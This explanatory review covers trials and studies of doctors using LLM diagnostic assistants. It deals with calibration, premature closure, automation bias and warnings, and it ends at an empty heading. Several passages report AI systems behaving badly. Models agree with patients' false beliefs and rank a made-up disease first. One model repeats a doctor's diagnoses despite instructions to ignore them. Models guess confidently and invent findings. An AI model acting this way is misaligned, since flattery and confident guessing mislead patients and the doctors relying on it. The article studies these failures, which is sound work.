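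The last trial replaced written cases with spoken consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid each interviewed 20 simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI "copilot" listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors had the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% of those without it. Their first diagnosis was also correct more often with the copilot, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the copilot took about 11% longer. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the copilot.

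| Trial | Participants | AI | Control group could use | Measure | With AI v. without | Adjusted effect (95% interval) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | GPT-4 | Ordinary references | Reasoning score | 76% v. 74% | +2 points (−4 to 8) | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 27 doctors | Customised GPT-4 | Ordinary references | Reasoning score | 85% v. 75% | +9.9 points (4.7 to 15) | 87% |
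| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 43 doctors | Customised GPT-4 | Ordinary references (same doctors, before the AI) | Reasoning score | 82% v. 75% | +6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 87% |
| Roemer and colleagues | 68 students | GPT-4o | Ordinary references | First diagnosis correct | 77.5% v. 32.4% | Odds ratio 7.0 (3.8 to 14.4) | 71.6% |
| ALLIANCE | 82 doctors | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary references | First diagnosis correct | 33.3% v. 35.0% | Odds ratio 0.99 (P = 0.98) | 33.3% |
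| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 doctors | GPT-5 | Nothing | Correct in top three | 57.5% v. 37.2% | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.5 to 5.2) | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 doctors | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Nothing | Correct in top three | 74.6% v. 62.3% | Odds ratio 2.7 (1.2 to 6.1) | No clear difference from doctors |

### Why the results differ

The ALLIANCE result is the easiest to explain. Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases, as often as the doctors who used it, so they could not have gained much by trusting it more. The three cases were rare diseases, including Cogan syndrome, which attacks the eyes and inner ears. Other models also do poorly on rare diseases. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison in which four general-purpose LLMs named the exact diagnosis in 35% of 60 vignettes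 of rare rheumatic diseases. The students' cases were typical presentations of better-known diseases, and GPT-4o alone diagnosed 71.6% of them correctly. Unlike the ALLIANCE doctors, those in the GPT-4 trial had good advice available but gained little from it.

An AI should have more room to help on difficult cases, provided it can solve them. In the copilot trial, doctors did 44 points better with the AI on the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points worse on the easiest quarter. These figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as hard if unassisted doctors got it wrong, and each case had only about three unassisted consultations on average. If those doctors did badly by chance, the case would count as hard, and the next doctors would tend to do better on it with or without the AI. The same problem affects their finding that the weakest doctors gained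 most.

The results also depend on what the comparison group can consult. The nephrology and copilot trials gave that group nothing, but a doctor at work can at least search the web. In ALLIANCE, one group consulted the AI and the other consulted ordinary sources, and both answered each case before and after, which shows how much ordinary sources can help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary sources, so the trial would have seemed to favor the AI if it had left out the second group.

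Studies that only compare doctors' accuracy before and after they consult an AI need careful interpretation. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, read an LLM's suggestions and diagnosed the cases again the same day. Average accuracy rose from 59% to 83% among senior doctors and from 42% to 69% among less senior ones. Much of that gain is probably due to the AI, but the study doesn't show how much the doctors would have improved by taking a second look with a textbook.

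In the nephrology trial, doctors in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases before they saw GPT-5's suggestions. That was 12 points below the group that never had an AI. They may have been weaker doctors by chance, or they may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of the AI's effect than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

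Still, a weak comparison group can't explain the whole difference. The students without ChatGPT had Google and scored 45 points lower than the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group got a second attempt and spent over three and a half minutes longer per case, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

#### Should the doctor answer first?

Barish and colleagues advise hospital doctors to form an opinion before asking an LLM. Everett and colleagues tested whether the order matters and found no clear difference in the overall score. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 3 points higher, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Committing to an opinion first also can't explain why the other trials disagree, since doctors or students did this in the nephrology trial,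 the student trial and ALLIANCE.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may still protect doctors when the AI is wrong, though a trial in which the AI is mostly correct can't easily show this. But if the doctor then tells the AI their diagnoses, the AI may repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to ignore the doctor's diagnoses, but it sometimes failed to do so. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should probably write down their own diagnosis first and leave it out of the prompt.

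#### Advice on request

In the GPT-4 trial, doctors chose whether to consult ChatGPT and what to ask it. In the four trials that found a benefit, doctors automatically received an AI's assessment of the whole case. This could plausibly explain the difference in results, but those trials also differed from the GPT-4 trial in the model, the cases or the comparison group, and none randomly assigned doctors to receive advice either on request or automatically.

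Doctors can benefit from an AI that responds only when asked, at least when deciding how to manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 92 doctors made management decisions for five written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 whenever they wanted scored 6.5 points higher than those who couldn't, and took about two minutes longer per case.

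The form of the advice may matter more than who starts the conversation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. Step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 points. A bare diagnosis raised it by 5 points and a ranked list of five by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance. These results give little support to the common recommendation to ask for a ranked list. However, the step-by-step advice was correct in 80% of cases, compared with 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. When the researchers kept only cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format.

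#### Experience and training

The students gained most, which might suggest that AI helps beginners more than experts. The nephrology trial found no clear difference by specialty, years of experience or how often doctors used LLMs, but it was too small to rule one out. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors who used ChatGPT more than monthly gained 5 points and the rest gained nothing, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that this difference could also be due to chance. Bentegeac and colleagues point to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors first took a course in using AI. Those with the AI scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. Training may have contributed to the gap, but we can't tell how much from these two scores.

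### Why a doctor with an AI can do worse than the AI alone

A doctor can fail to benefit from a good model by never asking it, by telling it too little, or by rejecting a correct answer. The chat logs from the GPT-4 trial give some idea of how much the first two matter. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman et al., 2025) examined 95 of the trial's cases and found that doctors rarely ignored ChatGPT altogether. For four of the six cases, one or two doctors didn't use it.

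Some doctors pasted the whole case into the model, some pasted parts of it, some summarized it, and many entered a short query as they would in a search engine. One doctor interviewed for the study wanted to check an idea and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". A doctor who asks only about angina won't find out whether the model would have ranked another diagnosis first.

Siden and colleagues found that doctors who pasted in the whole case did not score higher than those who didn't. They had expected a difference because Goh and colleagues had suggested that better prompts might close the gap. The result is evidence against incomplete prompts as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the doctors chose their own approach. Doctors who already knew the answer might have typed one short question and scored highly, which would hide the advantage of pasting in the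 whole case.

Rejected suggestions matter more, at least in the nephrology trial. In 178 evaluations, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 had the right one on the screen. Participants corrected only 85 of them (48%). They lost just one of 69 correct first answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. The effect of each kind of mistake on final accuracy is roughly:

final accuracy ≈ r × (1 − l) + (1 − r) × s × u

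Here r is the share of doctors' first answers that were right, and l is the share of those right answers that doctors then gave up. Among the wrong first answers, s is the share for which the AI had the correct diagnosis, and u is the share of those AI diagnoses that doctors accepted. The published figures imply about 272 answers in the AI group, which gives r = 0.25, l = 0.01, s = 0.88 and u = 0.48. With these values, the formula gives 56%, close to the reported 57.5%.

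Doctors accepted 48% of GPT-5's corrections. If they had accepted 80%, they would have matched GPT-5's own score of 77%. If they had accepted all of them, they would have scored about 90%, higher than GPT-5, because they were sometimes right when it was wrong. They fell short mostly because they saw the right answer and kept their own wrong one.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with an older kind of AI. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of people working with AI in health care and found that people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone less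 often than expected.

However, accepting more advice can also lead to misdiagnosis, as a case in the student trial shows. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before using ChatGPT, 73.5% of the students in the AI group had the right diagnosis. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood, and after using it only 52.9% of the students were right. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for that disease and kept their original answer. ChatGPT made this mistake on its own, whereas other trials plant errors to measure how often doctors follow them.

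Over all three cases, the students still did better than ChatGPT alone, by 77.5% to 71.6%. That result is rare, but the difference is six answers out of 102, and only a larger trial could show that the students added something.

### Who chose the facts?

The strongest defense of the doctors is that written cases favor the AI, because somebody has already picked out the relevant findings. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's 92% score therefore depended partly on the clinicians who wrote the cases, and they warn against reading their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor.

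The copilot trial removed some of this help, since the AI received only what the doctor and the simulated patient said. Its high-likelihood suggestions were wrong in 98 of 260 consultations, and its accuracy alone did not differ clearly from that of unassisted doctors. This fits the objection, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial difference, and a copilot may reason less well when it has to keep up with a conversation. In the AMIE experiments with actors, however, the AI diagnosed more accurately than doctors even from transcripts of the doctors' own interviews, so an AI's lead can't come only from carefully written cases.

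Doctors in these trials read the same case as the AI, so extra information about the patient can't explain why they rejected correct suggestions. With a real patient, a doctor may have noticed grey skin and sweating, or know that the patient plays down every symptom. Giving the AI less weight may then be right more often than it was in the nephrology trial, which would make the habit less worrying.

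## Why do these systems give wrong diagnoses with confidence?

AI systems give confident wrong diagnoses largely because they settle on an answer before they have the fact that would decide the case. Their confidence can then keep rising even if the answer is wrong. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence did not drop when it was likely to be wrong. Such a drop would make it much easier for a doctor to decide when to overrule an AI.

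### Measuring confidence

A system is well calibrated if the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of LLMs answering clinical questions with missing information, expresses this as:

P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p

Here ŷ is the system's answer, y is the correct one, c is the stated confidence and p is any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a system gives ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and six are correct. Its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a system that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer correct in only about one of every 80 sets of ten diagnoses.

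To summarize such gaps over a whole test, researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If the same system gives ten more diagnoses at 60% confidence and six are correct, the gap in that bin is zero and the ECE over all 20 answers is 15 points.

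A useful confidence figure needs a low expected calibration error (ECE), but it also has to be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time could attach "60%" to every diagnosis and get a perfect ECE of zero, but nobody could tell from the figure which diagnoses to doubt.

Results also depend on what a study counts as confidence. *Stated confidence* is a number or a word such as "probably" in the answer. The model generates it like any other text, so it may reflect how doctors usually write as much as the state of the evidence. *Internal probabilities* are the numbers a model computes for each possible next word. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses the probability of each candidate diagnosis when the model has to name one. It also measures how likely the model is to submit a diagnosis at that point. A model may give reflux only a slightly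 higher probability than the alternatives and still be almost certain to submit a diagnosis.

*Agreement between repeated answers* can be used to estimate a model's confidence without access to its internal workings. If someone asks the same question ten times and gets "angina" seven times, the estimated confidence is 70%. This method detects inconsistent answers, but a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

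### AMIE grew surer either way

AMIE's internal notes contained a probability for each diagnosis on its working list, updated after every exchange. In an appendix to their paper, Brodeur and colleagues compared the 55 chats in which AMIE's first diagnosis was correct with the other 43. They tracked the probability AMIE gave its leading diagnosis and the entropy of the list, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread:

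H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Five diagnoses at 20% probability each have an entropy of 2.3 bits. If one rises to 80% and the others fall to 5% each, the entropy drops to 1.1 bits.

AMIE's confidence rose and its entropy fell in both the 55 successful chats and the other 43, with no significant difference in uncertainty between the two groups. Its diagnoses became more accurate only in the successful chats, so in the others the extra questions raised its confidence without improving its accuracy.

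Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the accuracy of AMIE's list of diagnoses at each turn. AMIE ran on the same model for the first 50 chats, so the scores may repeat AMIE's mistakes about which diagnoses were close enough to the correct one. But the finding that AMIE's confidence didn't distinguish successful chats from unsuccessful ones doesn't depend on these scores, because physicians decided which chats were successful and the confidence figures came from AMIE.

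Even in the unsuccessful group, AMIE listed the right diagnosis in 33 of the 43 chats, though lower down, and left it out in only ten. AMIE might have been less certain in those ten, but such a small sample would be unlikely to show it.

Doctors have much the same problem. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy or to the difficulty of the case, and the doctors in the ALLIANCE trial were also overconfident. A doctor's certainty is therefore a poor way to check whether AMIE's confidence is justified.

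### Answering too soon

In medicine, premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before there is enough evidence. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five leading models on 500 medical exam questions from which they had removed the correct option. The models should have pointed out the problem or declined to answer, but they chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. They did so about as often on 490 questions from an African question set.

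These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the multiple-choice format strongly pushes a model to pick an answer. With open-ended questions, the models answered inappropriately in 30% of 861 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. The rate was 78% for 191 questions that physicians had written to trick the models. The 30% figure is closer to ordinary use, although it is an average over five models.

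*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) measured when AI models made diagnoses as psychiatric cases were revealed to them in stages. Experts had marked the earliest stage at which a diagnosis was justified. Without a prompt to hold back when unsure, the models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before that stage. Models often gave a diagnosis when the experts would have asked for clarification, and were less accurate when they received a case in stages than when they received it all at once.

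*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) provides good evidence that most of that drop in accuracy came from answering early, rather than from difficulty combining facts from several messages. The researchers split existing cases into pieces and released them over several turns. When they held back the request for a diagnosis until the end, accuracy returned almost to the level for undivided cases. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger a premature answer when they appeared near the start, perhaps because test results usually come near the end of a written case.

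### Failing to revise

Models often drop a premature diagnosis when better evidence arrives, which makes it matter less. In the same benchmark, models switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one up to 10.6 times as often as they switched from the right one to a wrong one.

This seems to contradict the Boston results, where 43 of AMIE's lists didn't improve. The difference may lie in who chooses the evidence. A benchmark that releases a case in prepared pieces will eventually supply the decisive fact, whatever the model's current diagnosis. In a conversation, the model has to ask for that fact, and AMIE chose its questions partly based on its current hypotheses. It may never have received the evidence that would have led it to revise them.

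#### How reflux can hide angina

Suppose the bus driver tells a chatbot that he has had a tight, burning feeling in his chest this week but doesn't mention the stairs. This example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, assumes that only reflux and angina are possible. The system starts by giving reflux four times the probability of angina, then asks sensible questions about reflux.

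| Question | Answer | What the answer does to the odds | Reflux : angina | Probability of reflux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Is it worse after meals? | Yes | 1.5 times as likely with reflux | 6 : 1 | 86% |
| Is it worse lying down? | Yes | 1.5 times as likely with reflux | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Do antacids help? | A little | 1.5 times as likely with reflux | 13.5 : 1 | 93% |
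| Does it come on with effort and ease with rest? | Yes | 20 times as likely with angina | 0.7 : 1 | 40% |

If the system stops after the antacid question, it will report reflux with 93% confidence. The driver has told the truth and the arithmetic is correct. The mistake was asking three questions in a row about the diagnosis the system already ranked highest, when none of them could have produced much evidence for or against angina. The answer to one question about stairs would have made angina the more likely diagnosis.

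The 93% is also too high. Someone who eats a large dinner shortly before bed may well answer yes to both of the first two questions for that reason, so the second yes adds less evidence than the first. A system that treats the answers as independent evidence will become overconfident even if it asks good questions.

A system should probably keep asking questions even if the 93% were accurate. There would still be a one-in-14 chance that a man who drives a bus has heart disease, and being wrong about reflux does far less harm than being wrong about angina. AMIE had a phase for distinguishing between its leading diagnoses, which should help in such a case. But that phase started from the hypotheses AMIE already had, so it would give little protection if angina had dropped off the list.

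### Agreeing with the patient

The driver may also name the diagnosis himself. If he writes "I'm sure it's just heartburn", some models will become more likely to diagnose heartburn without any new evidence, a tendency known as sycophancy. Training is probably part of the cause, since developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models on cases adapted from medical exams and a diagnostic benchmark. Another model played the patient and expressed wrong beliefs of several grades. The model under test ranked its diagnoses after each turn, so the researchers could see when the patient's beliefs changed them. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked the correct diagnosis first until the patient mentioned "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. Within one turn, the model ranked the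 made-up disease first instead. This single example, from a fairly small 2025 model, doesn't show how often this happens.

Some deference to a patient's own suspicion is reasonable. If a patient suspects gallstones because her mother and sister had them, a good doctor would count that family history as evidence. A system errs when it treats the patient's certainty as evidence in itself.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examined when users made a false claim in 1.2 million trials. In some trials, the user included the claim in the first question. In others, the user challenged the model after it had answered correctly. Only the second design clearly shows deference, because a model that agrees with a false claim in the first question might have made the same mistake without it. Another language model judged all the trials, and its judgments were checked against human ones.

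*The Patient Is Always Right?* cites work by Christophe and colleagues suggesting that larger models are less likely to go along with a user's false belief. But models that reason at length before answering may end up justifying that belief. The patient then gets a wrong diagnosis with a persuasive explanation, which is arguably worse than plain agreement.

Models can also defer to doctors, as the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues did when doctors entered their own diagnoses first. A doctor who takes the model's agreement as an independent second opinion will become more confident for no good reason.

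### Inventing findings

An LLM generates text that is likely to follow what came before, and a typical description of angina includes pain spreading to the left arm. A model that has diagnosed angina may therefore add arm pain to its summary even though the patient never reported it. The false symptom is particularly misleading because it appears to support the diagnosis that led the model to add it.

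In supervised dialogue, invented facts seem to be rarer than the other faults. The published Boston paper reports a hallucination in one of 98 conversations, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The earlier trial with actors found no significant difference between AMIE and doctors in invented facts.

The risk is probably greater if the question already contains false information. *The Patient Is Always Right?* describes other experiments in which researchers deliberately gave models wrong information. Up to 80% of the answers about a toxic substance gave no indication that anything was wrong.

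#### Why a model guesses

Exams and benchmarks help to explain why models fill gaps. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and no answer earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering pays whenever:

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the reward, which may be closer to the stakes of missing angina, the threshold rises to 90%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Developers who train and choose models for high scores on such tests should expect those models to guess.

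Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, built a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Health is one of its six domains, but this is a test of factual recall with no patients and no history to take. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

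The rate shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. The September and November figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the February figures for Google's models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026).

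| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Autumn 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Autumn 2026 | 4% |

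The rise from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 may not be real, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

A very knowledgeable model can also have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, or roughly 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but that alone is not a reason to choose it for diagnosis.

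### Misjudging how common a disease is

A model's estimates of how common diseases are come largely from text, and people don't write about diseases in proportion to how often they occur. They write far more about heart attacks than about strained chest muscles, though such strains are common. A model can also learn the true frequencies from textbooks, but it doesn't necessarily apply them to a particular patient.

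*MoBayes* (2026) compared an LLM working alone with a system in which the LLM handled the conversation and a separate program calculated the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The researchers grouped 49 diseases as common, medium or rare. The combined system did about equally well on all three groups, but the LLM alone did much worse on the rare diseases. The researchers attribute this to the LLM's training text, in which more common diseases appear more often.

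A doctor who accounts for how rare a disease is will miss more rare diseases but be right more often overall, so the LLM's lower accuracy on them isn't necessarily a mistake. More worryingly, the LLM also declined to diagnose rare cases more often, yet was still less accurate on those it did diagnose. It evidently had some signal that these cases were difficult, but the signal didn't identify the ones it would get wrong.

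The opposite error is to forget that a disease is rare when a test comes back positive. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), only about 7% of women with a positive mammogram have breast cancer, but physicians asked for that figure often say 80%, which is instead the share of cancers that the test detects. This makes them overconfident by more than 70 percentage points, and an LLM trained on human writing can learn the same confusion.

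### Are newer models better calibrated?

Newer models guess less often than the models of a year ago, at least on general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when its test launched in November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google and OpenAI have since cut their models' hallucination rates sharply from one version to the next without losing accuracy, so the models didn't improve just by knowing more.

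It is less clear that they are better calibrated about diagnoses. Medical studies published in 2026 still find overconfidence, though mostly in models smaller or older than today's leading ones. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of openly available models on questions about medical images. All were overconfident under every condition, and larger models were no better than smaller ones. *When Confidence Fails* describes the same overconfidence when clinical information is missing or none of the options is correct.

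Higher accuracy can also make a system's calibration look better than it is. A system that assigns 90% confidence to every diagnosis is overconfident by 30 points if it is right 60% of the time, but by only 5 points if it is right 85% of the time. The gap is smaller, but the system's confidence still does not distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. To show progress on this, a study would have to report whether confidence is lower for wrong diagnoses, as Brodeur and colleagues did for AMIE.

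Developers can train or adjust models to express confidence more accurately. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that its method reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 40% on average on medical image questions. A reduction of that size would shrink a 30-point gap to 18 points, which is still large.

*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) reports a more striking result with diagnoses, using a model trained to argue for its diagnosis and label its confidence low, medium or high. Wrong answers labelled high-confidence made up 3.1% of the total, compared with 17.4% for a similar model trained in a single stage. High-confidence answers were right 82.2% of the time. These figures imply that the model labelled only about one answer in six high-confidence, so although the label was informative, a doctor would usually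 have had to do without it. The test was also small, with 50 cases run five times each.

### When doubt helps

A system can easily avoid overconfidence by expressing doubt about everything, such as by giving a long differential diagnosis. But adding suggestions to AMIE's list stopped helping after the seventh. The fourth to seventh suggestions added the correct diagnosis for 15 of the 98 patients, and the eighth to tenth added it for none.

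Each extra diagnosis on a list can cause harm, as when the Boston patient became anxious after AMIE listed cancer. The supervising physicians also worried that such a system might reinforce health anxiety and produce overly broad lists in complicated cases. They raised these as possible problems and did not count how often they occurred, but a patient would probably struggle to make good use of ten diagnoses with no indication of which ones matter.

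A system's expression of doubt is more useful when it states which fact is missing. For example, it could tell a patient with chest discomfort that this sounds like reflux, but that tightness when he climbs stairs could be his heart and would mean he should see a doctor today. He can then check whether he has that symptom, which helps him more than being told he may have reflux, angina or a strained muscle.

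## Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Doctors notice some of an AI's errors but miss enough to become less accurate, even after training to check its answers. In Boston, AMIE was no less confident when its leading diagnosis was wrong, so a doctor using such a system has to spot the mistake from the case itself. How often doctors do this varies widely between experiments. After seeing wrong advice, kidney specialists and their colleagues gave up only one of 69 correct answers, while doctors answering questions about skin disease gave up about a third of theirs.

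### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Following a machine's advice is often sensible, although automation bias, the tendency to rely on such advice too much, was a concern in aviation and later in medicine. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse will happen in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When only one of them is right, it is the AI about four times in five, so a doctor with no other information should accept the AI's answer.

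Doctors usually have evidence besides the AI's answer, because they can question and examine the patient. Reliance on the AI becomes a bias when they stop using what they find. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. The bus driver's doctor would make an error of commission by accepting the AI's diagnosis of reflux after hearing that the driver's tightness comes on when he climbs stairs. Failing to order a heart tracing because the AI didn't suggest one would be an error of omission.

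People defer to other people much as they defer to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

Average accuracy can rise even while some doctors abandon correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, therefore measure separately how often doctors correct their wrong answers when the AI is right and how often they keep their right answers when the AI is wrong. A doctor who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

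### Three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested whether doctors notice when the AI is wrong. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

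| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

As in the Kenyan trial, the adjusted figures account for chance differences between the groups, which are likely with only 22 doctors in each. The adjusted gap is wider than the raw one, which suggests the doctors who received flawed advice had some advantage that hid part of the harm.

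According to the registry entry on MedPath, graders could give half marks for a reasonable alternative in the first-choice score. The spread of the scores implies that they seldom did, so the figures are close to the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

Both adjusted figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases and only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Doctors would still have diagnosed a little over half of the flawed cases correctly. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from doctors who never opened the recommendation and so never saw the error.

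Both groups had an AI, as the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) specified. The trial therefore shows how much the planted errors hurt the doctors' performance, but not whether the doctors would have done better without any AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy to well below that level.

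Qazi's trial had no untrained group either, so although a 20-hour course didn't prevent the problem, it may have reduced it. Experience also gives only partial protection, at least in radiology. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row.

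### A warning beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could help doctors notice AI errors. In the study, 72 doctors trained in AI received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every doctor, the recommendations contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw a two-part warning when they opened a recommendation. The top part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to keep expectations realistic. The bottom part showed a percentage rating and a traffic light for that case, based on the average rating from three LLMs from different model families.

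According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and orange if it was higher but under 100%. It was green only at 100%, and even then the doctor saw a general caution.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be very small or almost twice the estimate. The two parts of the warning always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the doctors needed both.

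The 7.6-point gain is an average over correct and flawed recommendations. A red light on a correct recommendation could lead a doctor to reject it. Such losses would matter more in a clinic than in the trial, because a good AI is right much more than half the time. The table shows what would happen if the warnings lowered scores on correct recommendations by various hypothetical amounts while still producing the trial's average gain.

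| Loss on sound advice | Gain on wrong advice needed to match the trial | Net effect if the AI is right in 50% of cases | Net effect if it is right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 points | +7.6 points | +1.5 points |
| 2 points | 17.2 points | +7.6 points | −0.1 points |
| 5 points | 20.2 points | +7.6 points | −2.5 points |

If the AI were right nine times out of ten, a loss of two points on sound advice would cancel the warning's benefit. A hospital considering such a warning would need to see separate results for sound and wrong advice.

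Planted errors probably also make the traffic light look better than it is. The researchers wrote these errors into the recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to share them. But models trained on much the same text may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. All three might then give a wrong diagnosis a high rating, and the doctor would see orange or even green.

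### Errors that nobody planted

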